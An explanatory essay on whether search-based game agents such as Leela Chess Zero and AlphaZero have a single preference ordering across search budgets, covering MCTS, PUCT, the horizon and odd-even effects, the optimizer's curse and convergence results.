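# Whether a search-based agent has one preference ordering across compute budgets

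## What would it mean for a search-based agent to have one preference ordering?

A search-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by looking ahead. It works out what situations its possible actions could lead to, scores those situations, and returns the action that scores best. The strongest chess and Go programs work this way, and engineers have applied the same methods to vehicle routing, scheduling and chemical synthesis planning. Such a program can search for a millisecond or an hour, and the action it returns may depend on how long it searches.

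Leela Chess Zero, an openly available chess program, can choose different moves in the same position depending on how much it searches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) presents 8,648 chess puzzles, each with one clearly best line of play, in which Leela's neural network finds the winning move partway through its computation and then outputs a different one. The winning line gives up material in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and the move the network outputs instead is usually a quiet one. In a puzzle where the network outputs a quiet move, X, instead of a winning sacrifice, Y, Leela plays X if it may examine only the current position, and Y given enough search. The position, the rules and the network are the same both times, so it is unclear which move Leela prefers.

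One reason to think Leela prefers Y is that the longer search uses more information. But an even longer search might return a third move, and it is not obvious why that move should determine what Leela prefers. Leela may also have no preference between moves as such, only between won and lost games. The answer depends on what a preference ordering is and what it orders, and both questions are easier to answer knowing roughly how the program chooses a move.

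### From a position to a move

The *planner* is the search procedure, which looks ahead from the current situation and returns an action. The *evaluator* is a learned function that scores a situation without searching further. Most modern agents also have a *prior*, a set of learned probabilities over actions that the planner uses to choose which actions to search first. The *budget* is the amount of search the agent may do for one decision, which programmers measure in simulations, positions (also called nodes), depth or seconds.

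Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes a single neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move, which serves as the prior, and a number, which is the evaluator's estimate of the game's result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). AlphaZero learns both from games against itself. Training moves the number towards the results of those games and the probabilities towards the moves that the planner favoured after searching. The prior therefore imitates earlier searches, and a program that moves without searching is playing its guess at what a search would choose. That guess can disagree with the evaluator, even though one network produces both. In 97.0 percent of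 the puzzles above, Leela's evaluator gives a better chance of winning to the position after Y than to the position after X.

Compute budgets can vary widely, even for one program. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. In its matches, it had three hours per game plus 15 seconds for each move. Silver and colleagues report a search speed of 60,000 positions per second, which comes to about 900,000 positions in those 15 seconds alone. A program that has to spread three hours over a game of unknown length may also spend different amounts of time on different moves.

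The planner in both programs is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 with a Go program, Crazy Stone. It keeps a tree in memory, with the current position at the root, the positions one move away below it, and so on down. At first the tree contains only the root. The planner then repeats a loop, and each pass through the loop is one simulation. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break the loop into four steps:

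1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner goes down the tree, picking one move at each position, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it obtains a score for the new position. In the original method it plays random moves to the end of the game and takes the result. AlphaZero and Leela use the evaluator's estimate instead.
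4. Backpropagation: it carries the score back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gets one more visit and a new average score.

Selection is the delicate step, because the planner has to divide its budget between moves that have scored well and moves that it has hardly tried. At each position s, AlphaZero picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

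Here Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulations that went through the move, P(s,a) is the prior's probability for it, N(s,a) is its visit count, and N(s) is the total visit count of all the moves at s. C sets the amount of exploration and grows slowly during the search. Suppose that C is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through a position, 99 of them through a move with a prior of 0.8. The second term, a sort of bonus for promising moves, is 0.8 × 10 / 100, or 0.08, for that move. For an untried move with a prior of 0.05, it is 0.05 × 10 / 1, or 0.5, so the planner will soon try that move. As *Chess AI* (2021) explains, the search relies on the prior at first and increasingly on the sampled averages as visits accumulate.

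An older family of planners searches to a fixed depth. The planner generates the lines of play up to, say, four moves, has the evaluator score the final positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side takes its best option at every turn. With iterative deepening, it does this for depth one, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last depth it completed. Stockfish, the conventional chess engine that AlphaZero played against, belongs to this family, with many refinements that let it skip lines of play.

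When its compute budget runs out, an MCTS planner has to choose a move from its search tree. Winands's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* gives two rules for this, playing the move with the most visits or playing the move with the highest average score. Leela counts visits, and so does AlphaZero in matches. The video-game agents tested in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, Sironi and colleagues, 2016) compare averages. The two rules usually pick the same move, since selection sends most simulations to the moves that score well. But if move A has 600 visits and an average of 0.55, and move B has 200 visits and an average of 0.58, counting visits gives A and comparing averages gives B. The agent's choice therefore depends on which rule the programmer picked as well as on the finished search tree.

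MCTS and iterative deepening are both *anytime algorithms*, which means a user can stop them at any moment and still get an answer. The idea goes back to a 1988 paper by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) define such an algorithm as one that runs through a sequence of internal states, each computed from the one before in constant time and each sufficient to select an action. One long search therefore contains every choice the agent would have made at smaller budgets. An observer can pause the search at 100 simulations, read off a move, and let it continue. Silver and colleagues published snapshots of AlphaZero's search, taken between 100 and 1,000,000 simulations, for a position from a game against Stockfish. The search explored the pawn move c6, and AlphaZero eventually played d5.

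### Orderings and choices

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* lists both among the axioms that yield expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities.

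Economists infer such rankings from behaviour, and call them *revealed preference*. If an agent takes X when it could have had Y, then X ranks at least as high as Y. A tester can easily run this experiment on a chess engine by restricting the search to two starting moves at a time and recording each choice. These choices may not form an ordering, even at one fixed budget. Świechowski and colleagues put the number of options in a typical chess position at about 35. With 800 simulations, a search can examine each of two moves far more closely than each of 35, so the engine's preference between two moves may depend on which others are available. A tester would therefore have to check whether the agent has an *ordering at a budget*, meaning a ranking that its choices reveal when every decision gets the same budget.

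It helps to write the agent's choice as a function of everything that can affect it:

c(O, b, r, h)

O is the set of options in a given situation, b is the budget, r is the random seed (the number a computer uses to generate its random draws), and h is the history, or whatever the agent has kept from earlier searches. Jacob and colleagues use a similar notation, in which the agent's goal and its budget are separate inputs. Leela's puzzles show the effect of changing b. In AlphaZero's training, r determines the noise added to the prior at the root. AlphaZero's developers also randomised its opening moves slightly against an opponent that played from a fixed book of openings, which avoided duplicate games but led to some losses. An example of h is *tree reuse*, in which a new search starts from the still-relevant part of the previous search tree. The version Soemers and colleagues tested multiplies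 the old scores and visit counts by a decay factor between 0 and 1 before the new search begins.

The agent has one preference ordering if there is a single complete and transitive ranking such that, for every set of options O, the choice c(O, b, r, h) is top-ranked in O whatever the budget b, seed r and history h. Changing the budget, seed or history can then change the choice only between tied options. A *reversal* is a choice of X over Y under one budget, seed or history and of Y over X under another, with the options unchanged. One reversal is enough to rule out a single ordering, unless X and Y are tied. Leela's choices of chess moves show such reversals, so it does not have one ordering over chess moves. Treating X and Y as tied would avoid this conclusion, but it would mean ranking the winning move equal to a clearly inferior one.

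The condition "with the options unchanged" matters because Leela would never reverse a preference if X-after-a-glance and X-after-a-long-search counted as different options. Gustafsson considers the general form of this move and rejects it. If outcomes may be divided without limit, any sequence of choices fits some ordering, and the requirement that preferences be orderly rules out nothing. He instead treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. By that test, a game won after ten milliseconds of thought per move and the same game won after ten seconds are presumably one outcome, at least where longer thinking has no downside.

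### Moves and outcomes

Gustafsson defines a *final outcome* as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. For AlphaZero, the final outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss. The agent has to estimate how likely a move is to lead to each outcome, so its ranking of moves depends on those estimates as well as on its ranking of outcomes. An agent can prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing at every budget, and still exchange move X for move Y because a longer search has changed its estimate of where Y leads. It would then have one ordering over outcomes and several over moves. Whether reversals between budgets are changes in estimates rather than preferences needs a separate argument.

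An observer can easily mistake the effect of limited search for a change in preference. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that contains an orange star and a blue star. When both stars are available, the agent goes for the orange one. When finding the way to the orange star takes more search, it heads for the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. An observer who inferred preferences from destinations would conclude that the agent's preference had reversed. Yet no fixed pair of unequal rewards for the two stars makes all of the agent's routes optimal, whereas a steady preference for orange combined with a limited look-ahead explains them all.

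Jacob and colleagues also tested whether an observer can recover the budget from behaviour alone. They simulated five maze agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, and their method identified these depths almost perfectly. It correctly predicted the agents' next action 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a standard model that treats poor choices as random noise. This was the most favourable case, because the method assumed the same search procedure that had produced the data. An observer who does not know the planner may be unable to tell a shallow search for one goal from a deep search for another.

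Much of the interest in whether an agent has one ordering comes from the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with minus the fees. In Gustafsson's example, a new professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The professor holds all three preferences at the same time. Leela's reversal involves only two moves and appears only when the budget changes, so a trader would have to change the budget between offers. Whether the trader could profit from this depends on who controls the budget and what the agent can foresee.

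## Why does a planner choose differently when it searches longer?

Leela's network and the rules of chess stay the same throughout a search, so a longer search can change the move only through how the planner uses the network's outputs. As the budget grows, the planner relies less on the prior, applies the evaluator to positions further from the current one, and picks the best of a larger number of scores. Each of these changes can reverse a choice, and the later choice is not always better.

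### The prior loses weight

AlphaZero picks moves inside the search tree using a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The rule adds a bonus of C · P · √N / (1 + n) to each move's average score, where P is the prior's probability for the move, n is the move's visit count, and N is the total visit count of all the moves. Each visit to a move lowers that move's bonus and slightly raises the bonuses of the others.

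Take a position with two moves, A and B. The prior gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Every simulation through A returns 0.50 and every simulation through B returns 0.55, so B looks better by 0.05 at every budget. C is 1.25, and the program plays the move with the most visits. PUCT sends the first seven simulations to A and tries B on the eighth. After that the two sums stay almost equal, because each simulation goes to the move with the larger sum and lowers it. When B's visits catch up with A's, both moves have N/2 visits, and equal sums mean that

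0.50 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √N / (1 + N/2) = 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √N / (1 + N/2)

This simplifies to N + 2 = 40√N, which gives N ≈ 1,596. The program plays A with a smaller budget and B with a larger one, so it would play A with AlphaZero's training budget of 800 simulations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports chess matches in which AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move. With that budget the program would play B, although neither move's estimated value has changed.

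The example is a case of a general result. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that PUCT's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem. Let y(a) be the share of simulations that go to move a, and let q(a) be the move's average score. The visit shares come close to the y that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = C√N / (|A| + N)

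The first term is the average score under y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as y moves away from it. |A| is the number of moves. The planner therefore behaves as if departing from the prior lowered its score, and the weight of this penalty, λ, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

The solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a)), where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. For A and B to have half the simulations each, α must equal both 0.50 + 1.8λ and 0.55 + 0.2λ, so λ = 1/32. Setting 1.25√N / (2 + N) equal to 1/32 gives N + 2 = 40√N again. The same formula gives the shares at other budgets:

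| Simulations | λ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 85% | 15% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 64% | 36% |
| 1,596 | 0.031 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 22% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 7% | 93% |

Actual visit counts follow these shares closely. Grill and colleagues prove that PUCT always picks a move whose share of visits is at or below its target. If the target stays fixed, no share can be off by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point for two moves and 1,596 simulations. The target in the example changes as λ falls, so the bound does not strictly apply, but the calculation from PUCT itself does not depend on the bound.

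For two moves, the switch comes at about

N ≈ (2C × difference in prior / difference in value)²

Halving the difference in value quadruples the number of simulations needed. If B were better by only 0.01, the program would keep playing A until about 40,000 simulations. AlphaZero's C also grows slowly during the search, which delays the switch a little further.

A program that played the move with the highest average score would pick B as soon as it had tried B, so this reversal depends on the rule for the final choice. The reversal would remain if the exact solution of the optimisation problem replaced the visit counts, because the exact solution crosses over at the same point. Grill and colleagues built agents that use the exact solution, starting from a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man,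 which has up to 18 actions, their agent scored much higher than MuZero with 5 simulations per move, and the two scored about the same with 24 or more. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from giving the prior better targets to learn from, and acting on the exact solution added little. The experiment shows that visit counts are a crude signal when there are fewer simulations than actions, but it is weaker evidence of how often a finished agent would reverse its choice.

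### Deeper positions get different scores

The evaluator scores only the positions where the search stops. A program that looks four half-moves ahead ranks its moves by the evaluator's scores for positions four half-moves away, while a program that looks six ahead uses the scores for positions six away. A half-move, or ply, is one player's turn. With a perfect evaluator, both programs would rank the same moves best. Real evaluators make errors, and some of these errors depend on where the search stops.

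The best-known reason is the *horizon effect*. Berliner (1973) named it in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to an interaction between the evaluator and the rules for ending the search. If the program can delay an unavoidable loss, the delay may push the loss past the last position the program examines. The program then scores the delaying move as if it had prevented the loss.

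Suppose White is about to lose a knight, worth three pawns, but can delay the loss for a turn by offering a pawn that Black has to take. A search of two half-moves compares an ordinary move, after which Black takes the knight (−3), with the pawn offer, after which Black takes the pawn (−1), and returns the pawn offer. A search of four half-moves also reaches the capture of the knight after the pawn offer (−4), so it returns the ordinary move. If White has a second pawn to offer, a search of four half-moves can end with both pawns lost but the knight still on the board (−2), so it returns the first pawn offer. The search then needs six half-moves to return the ordinary move.

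After giving up the first pawn, a program that always looks two half-moves ahead faces the same comparison of −1 with −3 and gives up another. The lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe how such a program can sacrifice pawn after pawn until it has lost more than the knight was worth, and then lose the knight too. Each decision is the best one at that depth, but no single search compares the value of the knight with the total value of the pawns.

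Programmers knew about the problem early and had a partial remedy. In a *quiescence search*, the program continues past its normal depth wherever captures are still possible, so that the evaluator only scores quiet positions. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* works through one of Berliner's examples in which this is not enough. Black can win White's bishop by trapping it with the pawn move c4. A program playing White and looking three half-moves ahead first gives up a pawn to postpone this. On its next turn, it finds the bishop still in danger and gives up a rook for a lesser piece. The quiescence search misses the threat because c4 is not a capture. The Chess Programming Wiki also lists extensions, which make the program search certain moves, such as checks, more deeply.

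Extensions cause a problem of their own, because they make the program compare scores from different depths. *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017) reports an experiment with a well-known chess program and a large set of positions from real games. The scores of won positions tended to rise as the search got deeper, and those of lost positions tended to fall. A move can therefore score higher than another partly because the program searched it more deeply.

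Scores can also alternate between odd and even depths, which chess programmers call the *odd-even effect*. Nine years before he introduced Monte Carlo tree search, Coulom (1997), in *PROG*, a post to a computer chess newsgroup, gave the output of a program called Crafty for the starting position:

| Depth (half-moves) | Score for White | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | Nf3 |
| 2 | −0.174 | Nf3 |
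| 3 | 0.000 | Nf3 |
| 4 | −0.174 | Nf3 |
| 5 | −0.036 | e3 |
| 6 | −0.174 | e3 |
| 7 | 0.000 | Nf3 |
| 8 | −0.068 | Nf3 |
| 9 | 0.106 | Nf3 |

The score is higher at every odd depth than at the even depths next to it. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, explained in the same discussion that at an odd depth the side that moves first in the search has made one more move than its opponent. In the opening, an extra move usually brings another piece into play, which raises the score. The size of the swing depends on the program and the game. In *Asymmetrical evaluation*, Laurie posted output from another chess engine whose score swung by about 0.4 pawns between consecutive depths, and in *odd-even effect*, Shawul reported larger effects in reversi and Go.

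An odd-even swing in scores changes the ranking of moves only if the extra turn is worth more after some moves than after others, or if some lines end at odd depths and others at even ones. Hyatt noted that the first condition often holds, because a final move that develops a piece earns a bigger bonus than one that retreats. Crafty's switch from Nf3 to e3 and back does not follow the alternation between odd and even depths, so the odd-even effect cannot be the whole explanation. In Laurie's output, depths 4, 6 and 8 all give the same move, while depths 7 and 9 give two others. That fits an odd-even effect better, but it is a single position.

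Coulom tried to remove the alternation by giving the player to move a bonus equal to half the swing. His program's score then stayed nearly constant from depth 1 to depth 7, but the program still changed its move from d4 to e3 at depth 7. Hyatt mentioned that a program called BeBe used a blunter solution, searching only to odd depths.

Whether the search depth is odd or even can alone decide a planner's choice, regardless of the moves' true values. *The phenomenon of decision oscillation* (Levene and Fenner, 2023) proves this for a planner whose evaluator returns random numbers. The planner chooses between a move that leads to positions where both players always have many options and one that leads to positions where they always have fewer. If the search is deep enough, it almost always picks the move with more options at odd depths and the move with fewer at even depths.

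A small case shows why. Suppose that each player always has three options after move A and two after move B, and that the evaluator draws its scores evenly between 0 and 1. White assumes that Black will steer towards low scores and that it can itself steer towards high ones. The average scores of the two moves are then:

| Depth | Last to move | Move A (three options) | Move B (two options) |
|---|---|---|---|
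| 2 | Black | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | White | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | Black | 0.27 | 0.34 |

When White moves last, more options give White more random numbers to pick the highest from, so A looks better. When Black moves last, more options give Black more chances to find a low number, so B looks better. The scores contain no information about either move. Levene and Fenner leave open whether this also happens in practical programs, where neighbouring positions have related scores, and whether it is connected to the odd-even effect in chess.

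Random scores can be useful. Levene and Fenner cite experiments by Beal and Smith in which a chess program with a random evaluator played better the deeper it searched. They attribute this to the search favouring moves that leave a player more choice and the opponent less, and having more choice is usually an advantage in chess.

### The best of many noisy scores

The same mechanism works without an opponent. Suppose that a planner has to choose between a safe option, which it knows to be worth 0.20, and a branch in which it could later steer to any of several final situations, or leaves. Every leaf is in fact worth 0. The evaluator's scores for the leaves are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner gives the branch the score of its best-looking leaf, and a longer search examines more leaves:

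| Leaves examined | Average score of the best-looking leaf | Chance that the branch looks better than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 90% |

Any one score has a 97.7 percent chance of staying below 0.20, but the chance that all 100 do is only 10 percent. The planner therefore usually takes the safe option with a small budget and the branch, which is worth nothing, with a large one. The evaluator is no worse at the larger budget, but a longer search produces more scores for the branch, so a large error in the branch's favour is more likely, while the safe option has one fixed score.

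A decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average, because an alternative is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good alternatives and 1.54 with ten. It keeps rising with the number of alternatives, but more and more slowly.

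*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two steps. The chosen alternative, which has the highest estimate, has at least as high an estimate as the truly best alternative and at most as high a true value, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for the truly best alternative. That difference averages zero for the truly best alternative, because its estimate is right on average, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

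The example with the branch is close to a worst case, because all the leaves have the same true value. If some leaves are clearly better than others, the leaf with the highest score is more often the best one, and its score is less inflated. The inflation shrinks as the true values spread apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, and their *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised this to 0.54. For a spacing of two standard deviations, the correction raised the figure from 0.05 to 0.21.

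The effect is also weaker when the alternatives share errors. If the evaluator overrates every leaf by the same amount, picking the best-looking one adds no further inflation. A learned evaluator probably makes similar mistakes about similar positions, so 100 leaves from one branch may offer far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. Searching the same leaves again does not reduce the error if the evaluator is a fixed function, because it returns the same wrong number each time, whereas errors in the random playouts of the original MCTS average out.

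MCTS backs up averages rather than maxima, which dampens the effect at first. But PUCT sends more and more simulations to high-scoring positions, so the average drifts towards the highest scores. In a two-player game, the opponent's choices push scores down just as the planner's push them up. The two do not cancel exactly, and Levene and Fenner's model shows that the remainder can depend on who moves last.

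The usual remedy is to discount high scores. Before comparing options, the planner combines each score with a prior estimate of how true values are distributed. Suppose leaves in this kind of problem have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the evaluator's error. The best estimate of a leaf's value is then half its score. A leaf that scores 0.25 counts as 0.125, so the planner chooses the safe option. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by these corrected estimates removes the expected disappointment.

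Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. A hierarchical analysis answers part of this objection by estimating the spread of true values from the scores themselves, although the planner still has to know how large the evaluator's error is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the term, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did another paper a year later. If the scores of 100 leaves vary no more than they would from the evaluator's error alone, the true values probably hardly differ, and the planner should treat the highest score as luck.

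### Which reversals are corrections?

Reducing the prior's weight corrects an error when the search averages are more accurate than the prior. This happens in Leela's puzzles, where the network's preferred move is wrong and the search finds the winning one. But PUCT reduces the prior's influence based only on the number of simulations, even when the scores are unreliable. Suppose the prior gives 0.9 to the safe option from the last example and 0.1 to the branch, and errors happen to raise the branch's average score to 0.25. The priors and the 0.05 gap in scores are the same as for moves A and B, so the program again switches at about 1,600 simulations, but this time from the better option to the worse one.

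Looking further ahead corrects an error when it brings a real loss inside the horizon, as with the knight. The correction may not last, because another delaying move may push the loss back out. A reversal that comes only from switching between odd and even depths corrects nothing, and a programmer can filter out some of these reversals by comparing searches whose depths differ by an even number. Picking from more noisy scores introduces an error unless the planner discounts the scores. But more leaves also give the planner more chances to find a truly good one, so searching fewer leaves is not a general solution.

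If an agent chooses X after a short search and Y after a long one, an observer can't tell from those choices alone whether the longer search corrected a mistake or introduced one. The observer can get some evidence by tracking Y's score after the agent chooses it and searches the positions beyond it. If Y won because its score was too high by chance, the score should tend to fall, whereas a score that was right on average has no such tendency. A single fall proves little, because individual estimates go down as well as up, so the observer would have to follow many such choices.

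## Does the choice settle if the search runs long enough?

A planner that switches from X to Y as its budget grows may eventually stop switching. Larger budgets would then no longer change its ranking, and one could call that ranking the agent's real preference ordering and treat choices made with smaller budgets as approximations to it. This works only if the search converges and the final ranking belongs to the agent in some interesting sense.

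### What the convergence proofs establish

The best-known convergence result is about UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), the version of MCTS that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006. UCT has no prior. At each position it picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average score, n its visit count and N the visit count of the position. The logarithm grows without limit, so the bonus for a neglected move eventually outweighs any difference in average scores, and the planner tries the move again. It never abandons a move for good, but it tries the worse ones more and more rarely.

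The theorem covers problems that end within a fixed number of steps, D, with finitely many actions at each step and rewards between 0 and 1. The constant c has to grow in proportion to D. Under these conditions, the probability that the planner picks a wrong action at the root falls to zero at least as fast as some power of 1/n, where n is now the total number of simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove this by working backwards from the last decision, where each action has a fixed distribution of rewards, which is the standard case. One step earlier, the rewards drift because the planner's later choices are still improving, so the proof has to show that the drift shrinks quickly enough.

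The paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space, and one step turned out not to hold. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that it treats successive rewards as independent, but each reward depends on how earlier simulations changed the choices further down the tree. Average scores can therefore stray from their long-run values more often than a logarithmic bonus allows. Shah and colleagues replaced the bonus with one proportional to N^(1/4)/√n, which grows faster, and proved convergence for problems without chance events. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the underlying bounds to actions with random results. More recent papers cover hidden information (*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026)) and continuous problems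 (*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026)).

None of this shows that the original UCT fails to converge. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) describes logarithmic bonuses as insufficient to prove convergence, not as preventing it.

Shah and colleagues note that AlphaZero's bonus, C · P · √N / (1 + n), is closer to the repaired version than to the original. Their theorem still doesn't cover AlphaZero, because it requires a bonus that shrinks no faster than 1/√n as a move's visits increase, and AlphaZero's shrinks like 1/n. But the basic reason to expect convergence in a finite game still applies. A neglected move's bonus grows without limit, as long as the prior gives the move a probability above zero.

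### What fixes the limit

Each simulation adds a position to the tree, so in a finite game the search eventually reaches the end of every line of play, where the rules determine the score. The evaluator scores each position only once, when that position enters the tree, and the number of positions is finite, so the evaluator's scores make up a smaller and smaller share of the averages. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) reports a similar result for a version of UCT that can follow a ready-made policy at any position. That search converges however bad the policy is, although the argument relies on the 2006 analysis.

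When the search can reach the end of the game, the values it converges to depend on the rules and not on the evaluator. In chess, these values are win, draw and loss, so the limiting ranking has at most three tiers, and a checkmate in three moves ties with a win that takes eighty. The planner's choice between tied moves may never settle. Kocsis and Szepesvári avoid this complication by assuming a single best action.

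If the search stops at a fixed depth, the evaluator keeps its influence forever. The repaired algorithm in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* works this way. It looks H steps ahead and takes the evaluator's score for whatever it finds there. The error in its expected estimate of the root's value is at most

γ^H · ε₀ + a term that shrinks towards zero as simulations accumulate

Here ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error, and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and ε₀ = 0.2, an error of up to 0.18 can remain after any number of simulations. If two moves are closer in value than that, the evaluator's errors can determine which one the planner prefers in the limit. Chess programs usually don't discount (γ = 1), and the guaranteed improvement over the evaluator disappears as γ approaches 1.

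The limit then also depends on the search depth. In the earlier example of the threatened knight, a program that looks two half-moves ahead returns the pawn offer however long it runs, because it has already searched every position within that depth. At four half-moves, it converges to the ordinary move. If the limit defined the agent's "real" preferences, changing the depth setting would change them.

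Even in favourable cases, convergence can take a very long time. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, including some with two moves per position and a length of 20 half-moves. The number of simulations UCT needed to reliably find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the length of the game. This formula gives about a thousand simulations for these small trees, but about 10^62 for a chess game of 80 half-moves with 35 moves per position. Chess programs find good moves with far smaller budgets, but those moves are not guaranteed to match the ones the search would settle on if it ran indefinitely.

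### A chain that hides the best outcome

Convergence can also be far slower than that. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a simple problem, later known as the D-chain, on which UCT does extremely badly. The planner makes up to D decisions in a row, each to stop or continue. With D = 20, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second position gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the twentieth. Continuing at the twentieth position gives 1.0.

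The best plan is to continue every time. But until the planner has reached the end of the chain, every result it has seen after continuing is worse than 0.95, so stopping has the higher average. It finds the 1.0 only if the exploration bonus makes it continue at all twenty positions in a single simulation.

How long this takes with AlphaZero's rule can be worked out by hand. Suppose that C = 2 and that the prior gives each action a probability of 1/2, so the bonus is √N / (1 + n). Each simulation runs until the planner stops or reaches the end, and at a new position the planner tries stopping first. Let n_d be the number of simulations that have passed through the position d steps from the start, counting the one that first finds the 1.0. In that simulation, the planner chose to continue at every position, although the average for stopping there was at least 0.05 higher. The bonus for continuing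 must have made up the difference, which has two consequences:

- Continuing had fewer visits than stopping, since otherwise its bonus could not have been larger. Each position therefore has at least twice as many visits as the next one, or n_(d−1) ≥ 2n_d.
- The bonus for continuing was at least 0.05, which gives n_(d−1) > n_d² / 400.

The twentieth position (d = 19) needs two visits, because the planner tries stopping there first. Doubling nine times gives at least 1,024 visits for d = 10. For smaller d, the second inequality gives bounds of more than 2,621 visits for d = 9, 17,179 for d = 8 and about 738,000 for d = 7. Soon the number of digits roughly doubles with each step towards the start, and the first position (d = 0) needs more than 10^420 visits.

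In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) prove a double-exponential bound, 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), for the rule used by AlphaGo and its descendants. The O(log D) term is a correction that grows no faster than the logarithm of D. In the calculation above, it corresponds to the far end of the chain, where visits only double. No feasible budget comes close to such numbers. At AlphaZero's 60,000 positions per second, 10^420 simulations would take more than 10^415 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

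The original paper gave a much larger number, 10^156837, for a variant of UCT with a square-root bonus. Its derivation repeatedly squares an inequality, so the powers of D in the denominator should add up as 4 × (1 + 2 + 4 + …), but the paper has 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + …). With the correct powers, the bound falls below 1 and is uninformative. Orseau and Munos report an oversight in the original proofs for rewards between 0 and 1, and repair them. The conclusion still holds. For standard UCT, the bound is even worse than double-exponential, since it is a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D.

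The planner would stop immediately at every feasible budget, apart from possible ties in the first few simulations. Finding the 1.0 once wouldn't change its choice, because one good result hardly moves an average over so many visits.

Breadth-first search, a much simpler planner, examines all positions one step away, then all positions two steps away, and so on, and finds the 1.0 after at most 40 positions. Even if each stop led into a full tree of further moves with the same reward, it would need to examine only about two million. AlphaZero's rule does badly partly because it keeps returning to endings whose reward it has already found. A program that skipped endings it had already reached would find the 1.0 on its 21st simulation. The calculation also assumes a uniform prior and a fixed C. A learned prior that favoured continuing could make the search far shorter, and a good evaluator might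 predict the 1.0 from several steps away.

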